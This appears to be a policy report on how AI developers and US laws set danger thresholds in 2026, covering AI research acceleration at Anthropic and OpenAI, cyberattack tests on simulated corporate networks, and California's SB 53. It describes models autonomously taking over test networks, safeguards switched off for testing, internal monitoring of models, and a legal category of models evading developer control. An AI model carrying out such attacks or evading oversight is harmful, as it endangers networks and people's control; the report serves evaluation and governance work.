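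Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model can meet this threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
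- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company that doubled this rate would achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

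A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

These are outcome thresholds, but the outcome occurs inside the company, so outsiders cannot measure it without the company's records. Testing a single model cannot show whether a threshold has been crossed.

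### What staff report and what a trial measured

The easiest evidence to collect is the opinion of the people doing the research. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that its heaviest users' median estimate was that their productivity had doubled. The mean estimate was that it had more than tripled, so a few people must have given very high figures.

METR's 2025 randomised trial is a reason to doubt such estimates. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

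One possible reason is that people notice lost time less when the work takes less effort. Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output.

The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code thoroughly. In February, METR (2026) reported that returning participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), while newly recruited programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI's help with. The trial's control condition was becoming hard to maintain, as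 it was for the biologists who had to keep chatbots away from novices.

The amount of code produced is also an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Code quality is another concern. According to another METR note, when code written by recent AI agents passed a standard benchmark's automatic checks, project maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of it.

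*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its researchers work. This figure doesn't show how much of the agents' work was worth doing.

Even an accurate measure of productivity would not show how much AI speeds up research, and Anthropic warns in its policy against treating the two as the same. Suppose a project needs four weeks of programming and six weeks of training runs. If AI doubles the speed of programming, the project takes eight weeks instead of ten, so research moves only 1.25 times as fast.

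In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk from automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the published report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR considered the staff survey weak because of its small sample, its lack of detail and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because it had seen unpublished evidence.

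### Almost exactly double

By August 2026, Anthropic's tests of research tasks were also no longer useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that the best of them had saturated and that Anthropic was less confident in its "low" rating for this risk. The company turned to the trend in its models' overall ability and reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

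METR, which had access to the unredacted report, used the report's own figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In Anthropic's example, that rate would turn a ninefold yearly gain into a 76-fold one, just short of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

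METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic that autumn, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

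A threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so the data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The cause of the acceleration was also uncertain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though probably less in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

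*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, disputes the role of AI in the speedup. It points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Nobody credited the first jump to AI agents, which were not yet good enough. If Anthropic simply benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning, its pace may have doubled without meeting the threshold's automation requirement. The pattern fits this account, but METR had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not.

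In an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the prospectus covers the company's direction. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed in the system card too, given METR's estimate.

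The word "expect" in the policy allowed Anthropic to act before it had results. Benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had failed to notice a past acceleration until it was over. But forecasts are harder to check than results, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

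### A sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The other new evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 models, which OpenAI published in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training, and in this case the text came from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

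If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall of 0.156 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text rises by about 17%. The earlier rate corresponds to a rise of about 2% a year.

This measure doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, and it had not levelled off as the research tests had. But a sevenfold change in the loss is not a sevenfold change in the pace of research. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities, and nobody has shown how many points on a capability index correspond to a given fall in loss.

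The curve also does not show what caused the fast decline in loss. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the simplest explanation is a backlog. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw does not claim to have proved this but treats it as the default explanation. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, whereas the fast decline could continue if AI is doing the research.

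OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to use loss as a trigger. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems, so a company could stay within a loss limit while its finished models improved a great deal. The companies would also need a shared text to test on, since outsiders can't check a result on OpenAI's private code.

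### How the frameworks read at the end of 2026

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The table compares the main thresholds with those of 2025.

| Threshold | Wording in mid-2025 | Latest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Similar help, for chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
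| Anthropic, advanced weapons | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | Substituting for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, AI research | Automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, with a higher level for dramatic acceleration | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress |
| OpenAI, biology (High) | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | No published change |

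Anthropic has made some of its wording more exact. Footnotes to the threshold for novel weapons now describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. But the threshold for AI research no longer mentions an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic concedes that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds in that area.

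The larger change is in what Anthropic commits to do once a model crosses a threshold. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep risk acceptable whatever competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. It argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic also stopped tying each threshold to a fixed safety level, because it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed the threshold or what protections would then be enough.

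The November determination therefore did not require Anthropic to stop anything, but it brought forward plans such as ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system that logs critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

OpenAI loosened its framework earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version allowed the company to release High models with adequate safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI would also consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. It stopped testing for persuasion as a danger before release, and planned to handle it through its terms of use. Manipulation has since returned as a risk tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate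 document for legal compliance. That framework's four tiers match the dangers named in the EU's code.

OpenAI was rewriting its main framework by August 2026. By then, a model called Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in September, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. It does not appear to have published a finished replacement by early December. Who does this work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin) says the company denies it.

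### A company as judge of its own standard

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions as "a function of vibes". The company gathers a great deal of data, finds that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and then decides whether the improvement is enough to cross a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good. But the company stands to lose months of revenue, and it is interpreting wording that it wrote and can change.

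*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, similarly objects that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

The defence of relying on judgement is that a person can weigh evidence that no fixed score would capture. Anthropic's models saturated its research tests while the company still judged them to be well below its human researchers. A trigger tied to those tests would have gone off too early, and the tests could not have measured further progress. In November the company also declared a threshold met when the latest model's results did not require it to. This is some evidence against the simplest form of the criticism, that a company will always find its models to be just below the threshold.

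*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, offers a qualified defence of the looser policy. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep. But it also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

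Outside review is limited by what reviewers can see and publish. METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration independently and publicly disagreed with the company about how close it had come to the threshold. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR took no payment for the work, but readers still can't repeat the analysis.

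Anthropic's decisions would be easier to check if it published, before testing a model, which results would change its mind. For novel weapons, one such result might be a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from any team. The company could still use its discretion to override the figure, but it would have to explain why.

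## Cyberattack thresholds and a simulated corporate network

Hacking is easier to test than biological weapons, because a model can attempt an entire attack on a simulated network without hurting anyone. In July 2026 Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues used one such simulation to propose a trigger that all developers could share. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to translate an outcome threshold, based on the harm a model would add to the world, into a score threshold on a named test.

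### What three companies wrote

OpenAI defines its two cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating complete operations against fairly well-secured targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-secured critical systems, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-secured target when given only a broad goal.

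Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single cyberattack threshold, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. This is an outcome threshold but also partly a risk threshold, because expected harm also depends on how many people attack and how much damage they do. A model that automated attacks criminals already carry out cheaply might reach OpenAI's High threshold but add too little harm to reach Google DeepMind's.

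Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its May 2025 policy mentioned models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but Anthropic described the right threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". It dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The four remaining thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic continued to test its models' hacking skills, but no result could trigger an obligation. Hacking still had no formal rating in the company's risk report that August, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The blogger nevertheless considered hacking the biggest single cause of changes in the report.

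### A network with 32 steps

Anterola and colleagues chose "The Last Ones" (TLO), a simulation from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over.

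The model starts with access to the network. It has to explore, find weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords, and use each one to reach the next machine. Older hacking tests such as Cybench, which leading models have saturated, consist of separate puzzles instead. AISI usually allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt and counts the steps completed.

Anterola and colleagues collected these results:

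| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Other published figures differ for the last two models. AISI first reported 3 completions in 10 and an average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview. The figure of 6 comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which covers a newer version. For GPT-5.5, Anterola and colleagues cite OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), but the card gives 1 completion in 10, and AISI later reported 3.

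Ten attempts are also too few to rank the two models confidently. If the models were equally capable, a gap at least as large as 2 against 6 would occur about one time in six.

### What a completed attack shows

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. TLO has no security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, a clumsy first attempt might alert staff who then lock the intruder out, so an attacker might not get ten attempts.

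TLO also leaves out early and late steps of many real attacks, such as choosing a victim, getting in and avoiding being traced. Irregular, a security lab that tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, thought the model's weakness at staying hidden would limit its use in real attacks. OpenAI gave AISI both a version representing the launch model and one that refused fewer requests, so an ordinary customer might get less help than the test results suggest.

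A failure can be hard to interpret too. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office IT part of the network. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Two models in April 2026

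Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk, added safeguards and opened a trusted-access programme.

The system card explains why OpenAI stopped short of Critical. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's own simulated networks. It could also spend days searching widely used software for flaws and found some promising ones, but it did not turn any of them into a complete working attack by itself, mainly because it was poor at judging which leads to pursue. According to the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, OpenAI later applied the High label to one of its Instant models for the first time.

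Mythos Preview completed TLO more often than GPT-5.5, but this had no formal consequence under Anthropic's policy. Anterola and colleagues argue that a shared trigger would have activated safeguards for both models, and that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. The TLO result is weak support for the second claim because the network is not a hardened target. Mythos Preview also discovered an unknown flaw in the FreeBSD operating system without human help, which is better evidence because OpenAI's definition includes finding and exploiting flaws.

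The formal responses do not show which company was more careful. Anthropic, whose policy had no cyber threshold, restricted access more than OpenAI did. It limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations through an initiative called Project Glasswing, as daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview completes full cyberattack simulation for the first time* reports, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its customers. But if Anthropic had released its model widely, outsiders would have had no cyber threshold to hold it to.

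### From a test result to an amount of harm

To compare the companies' thresholds, Anterola and colleagues convert them into one unit, the expected damage per year:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They make this calculation for ten kinds of attack, first without AI and then with it. The total increase is the harm that AI adds. In their figures for stolen passwords, criminals make 80 million attempts a year without AI, succeed 10% of the time and do $10,000 of damage with each success, for a total of $80 billion. If AI raised the number of attempts by a tenth, to 88 million, and the success rate to 11%, the total would be $96.8 billion, or $16.8 billion more.

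A TLO result affects the second term. Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts, so the paper estimates its chance of success on TLO at about 60%. The paper uses this as evidence for the middle of five attacker tiers, which includes ransomware gangs. But TLO measures only the chance of taking over a network from the inside. If an attacker had a 20% chance of getting in, the overall chance of success would be 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, before accounting for any defenders.

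Anterola and colleagues also show how to multiply the chances of each stage of an attack. For the middle tier, they take the stages from a study of ransomware and get a product of about 8%. They treat this number as a placeholder and leave it out of their total.

They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. They then adjust the estimate for how the developer releases the model. The harm is lower if only vetted customers get access, and may be higher if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards.

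### Which inputs are guesses

The TLO results and the estimate of total cybercrime damage come from outside the paper. That estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For comparison, Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report a crime.

The researchers say that most of the other inputs are their own estimates, including how much AI increases attempts and how much vetting customers reduces exposure. They also chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm without AI would total $500 billion. The match with the outside estimate is therefore not evidence that the individual figures are right.

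The larger problem for a trigger based on TLO is that about 73% of the added harm, or $49.65 billion, comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, none of which TLO tests. Most of the total therefore depends on the researchers' assumptions about how much AI helps with simple crimes, not on whether a model can take over a network.

The calculation also assumes that AI does not help defenders. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from the simple crimes, and to $18.25 billion if it cancelled all of it.

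Anterola and colleagues are confident about only one result, that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They take the $1 billion reference figure from American law. The result holds even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime, which would reduce the added harm from $67.9 billion to about $13.6 billion. With their central figures, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion. They do not claim that any existing access programme achieves this, and checking would require data on how often vetting fails and how often users get around the safeguards.

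Anterola and colleagues would keep the trigger even if the dollar figures changed, because they think the first complete attack marks a real change in what models can do. The harm calculation gives a reason to care about TLO but does not determine where the threshold lies, so in practice the proposal is a score threshold.

For biology, they could not set a threshold because no single test was unsaturated, widely validated and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack. For AI research, they proposed a threshold of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Mythos Preview was below that threshold, at 2.66 times the trend.

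### A trigger that needs one success

The proposed trigger requires safeguards once a model's rate of full completions on TLO is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. The confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Anterola and colleagues chose this test so that the decision would not depend on one lucky run. Testers would use a fixed harness, a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts chosen in advance.

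They use the Clopper–Pearson (exact) method. For a result of 0 of 10, the lower end of the interval is zero. The upper end is the true success rate at which ten failures in a row would have only a 2.5% chance. If the rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10. This equals 0.025 when *p* is about 0.31, so the interval runs from 0 to 31%.

If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.03 to about 0.56. At the lower rate, the model would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least twice in 10 attempts. At the upper rate, it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding twice or less.

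| Completions in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Trigger applies? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 30.8% | No |
| 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% | Yes |
| 2 | 2.5% to 55.6% | Yes |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65.2% | Yes |
| 6 | 26.2% to 87.8% | Yes |

A single success puts the lower end of the confidence interval above zero, however many attempts were made, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. With one success in 1,000 attempts, the lower end is about 0.0025%. The rule is therefore met whenever the model completes the attack at least once, and the interval does not guard against a lucky run as intended.

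One advantage of this is that the disagreement between the published figures would not have affected the decision, because GPT-5.5 crosses the threshold with 1, 2 or 3 completions.

But the number of attempts matters greatly. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. A developer that wanted to avoid the duty would prefer few attempts, so the rule has to fix the number in advance. Counting any success can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long hacking challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 26%.

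The argument for setting the threshold at a single success is that attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Anterola and colleagues also think a threshold based on whether an attack has ever succeeded is harder to dispute than one based on a success rate such as 5%, which someone would have to justify.

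However, a fault in the simulation or a scoring mistake could trigger the duty by itself. A regulator could require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%, which would take three completions in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 would then have been below the threshold by the figure in OpenAI's system card and above it by AISI's later one.

Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 as below 5%, but ten failed attempts are too few to support that figure. A result of 0 of 10 is compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would fall below 5% only after 72 failures in a row. Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 15 of its attempts, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because AISI ran only five of them up to 100 million tokens. With five failures at that budget, the upper end is 52%.

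### Budget, harness and version

Models get further in TLO when they can use more tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. A model that fails all ten attempts at 100 million tokens might succeed at 300 million, and attackers can use more tokens than the test allows. If a trigger didn't specify a token limit, a developer could test with a low one and report that its model had never completed the attack.

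Whether a test is saturated can even depend on the token budget. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks with this cap, and on all six without it. AISI accepts that the cap understates what the models can do, but keeps it because success rates would otherwise be too high for the tasks to measure anything.

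A fixed budget becomes less realistic as computing gets cheaper. Raising it would keep the test closer to what attackers can afford, but new results would no longer be comparable with old ones.

The harness needs to be specified just as precisely. CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws, is a candidate for a higher level in Anterola and colleagues' scheme because the best published score on all 1,507 tasks was about 20%. But GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of the tasks with OpenAI's harness. A newer model, easier tasks and a better harness could each explain part of the gap.

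The rule must also identify the version of the model. Mythos Preview went from 3 completions to 6 without a change of name, and partners also received the newer version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The intervals for 3 and 6 overlap widely, so these results alone do not prove that the model had improved, but its new success on Cooling Tower also suggests improvement. If developers had to test only at launch, a later version could cross the threshold unnoticed.

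Anthropic made a broader argument against naming tests in advance when it stopped doing so in its own policy in 2024. It argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that a fixed test could miss new dangers or be too cautious. The history of AISI's simulations gives this argument some support.

### Is TLO saturated?

The best model succeeded at TLO only 6 times in 10. When The Decoder reported this result, it described AISI's tests as saturated, which was premature for TLO. But AISI did expect simulations without defences to stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it began building harder ones.

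The hardest so far is Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security than TLO and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Its construction took five months. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results on 2 December:

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
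|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so it could not distinguish the two strongest models even on their first attempts, although time and cost still could.

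The exact confidence interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts is 74% to 100%, so these results are much less ambiguous than those from TLO. AISI considers them consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Such an error could decide the outcome under a rule that requires only one success.

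Models that solve Zero Energy every time would probably complete TLO nearly every time, so TLO is probably saturated for the strongest models, though it can still rank weaker ones. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far in TLO as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If the best models all score near the maximum, that matters less for this trigger than for the EU's proposed index, which has to identify the most advanced models. A minimum threshold only has to separate models that can complete the attack from those that can't. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels for finding flaws without human help and for breaking into hardened networks. Zero Energy could test the second of these.

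TLO could therefore remain useful for open-weight models, which need testing before release. Unlike a laboratory trial of novices, a test of this kind is quick enough to finish by then. For example, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it.

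## American laws that define catastrophe by deaths and damage

Anterola and colleagues took their $1 billion reference figure for cyber harm from American law. California, New York and Illinois define the danger from frontier AI by the number of casualties and the cost of damage, and several proposals in Congress use similar definitions. Few duties under the state laws depend on anyone showing that a model could cause that much harm, even though the definitions resemble outcome thresholds.

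A law on AI has to identify whom it covers, describe the harm it is meant to prevent, and specify what brings each duty into force. One trigger could do all three, but the American laws mostly use compute and revenue to determine coverage, and casualties and damage to describe the harm. A duty usually takes effect when a developer releases a model or when a model reaches a threshold that the developer wrote itself.

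### The 2023 executive order

Similarly, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined dangerous models by the help they could give non-experts, but initially required developers to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the model could give such help.

No model on the market had used that much compute when the administration chose the figure, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation). Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The order therefore provided little evidence of how well the compute threshold matched the dangers in the definition, but states adopted the figure anyway.

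### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarised the definition of "catastrophic risk" when the bill was before it. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

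- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The model only has to contribute materially, so it can be one cause among several. The definition would still cover a case in which a terrorist also needed a laboratory and a supplier.

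The single-incident condition excludes much harm. Anterola and colleagues attributed most of the cyber damage in their estimate to phishing, email fraud and common malware. At $10,000 a victim, it would take 100,000 thefts to reach $1 billion, and they would count only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, omits this condition, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

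The casualty threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In mid-2025 the California and New York bills required reports of incidents that caused more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). No benchmark or uplift trial could distinguish a model that would contribute to 60 deaths from one that would contribute to 40. The threshold shows the scale of harm that concerns lawmakers, but testers can't measure a model against it.

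SB 53 contains a useful baseline. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The baseline therefore doesn't rise with each new model, and a developer can't argue that its model is harmless because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. But the exclusion concerns information, and a model may help a novice most by working out why an experiment failed, which may have no published equivalent.

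### Thresholds that developers write

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the digest on CalMatters. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not prohibit releasing a model that poses such a risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) treats the framework requirement as a demand for transparency about thresholds.

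Each company therefore chooses its own trigger for safeguards. It could use a score, a description such as Anthropic's "significantly help", or a general judgement that the risk is "acceptable", as xAI now does. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Under the law, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer does not follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

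This gives developers a reason to be vague, because precise promises are easier to break and to enforce. xAI removed its last numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect. There is no evidence that the law caused this, but a company worried about fines would have had reason to do the same.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends the approach of all three states. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, makes the related argument that companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report accepts that California needs stronger means of evaluation and better information about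 serious incidents.

### A model that passes a biology test

Suppose a company with $800 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model scores 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the average for expert virologists, but nobody has used it to cause harm.

The score doesn't affect whether SB 53 covers the model, which depends on the company's revenue and the training compute, and the company has no incident to report. When it releases the model, however, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

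Any further duty depends on what the company wrote in its framework:

| Threshold in the framework | What the company must do | What the Attorney General could prove |
|---|---|---|
| A score above 50% on this test requires stronger security | Provide the stronger security | A breach, if the score is above 50% and the security is missing |
| The model "meaningfully helps" novices | Assess the model as the framework describes | That the company skipped a promised step or misreported a result |
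| The risk must be "acceptable" | Make an overall judgement | Little, unless the company made no assessment or misled the public about it |

In the second case, the Attorney General would struggle to prove that the company had reached the wrong conclusion. The company could cite Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better on the main measure than those without it. The state could reply that the trial used models from 2025, but it would still need evidence about the new model.

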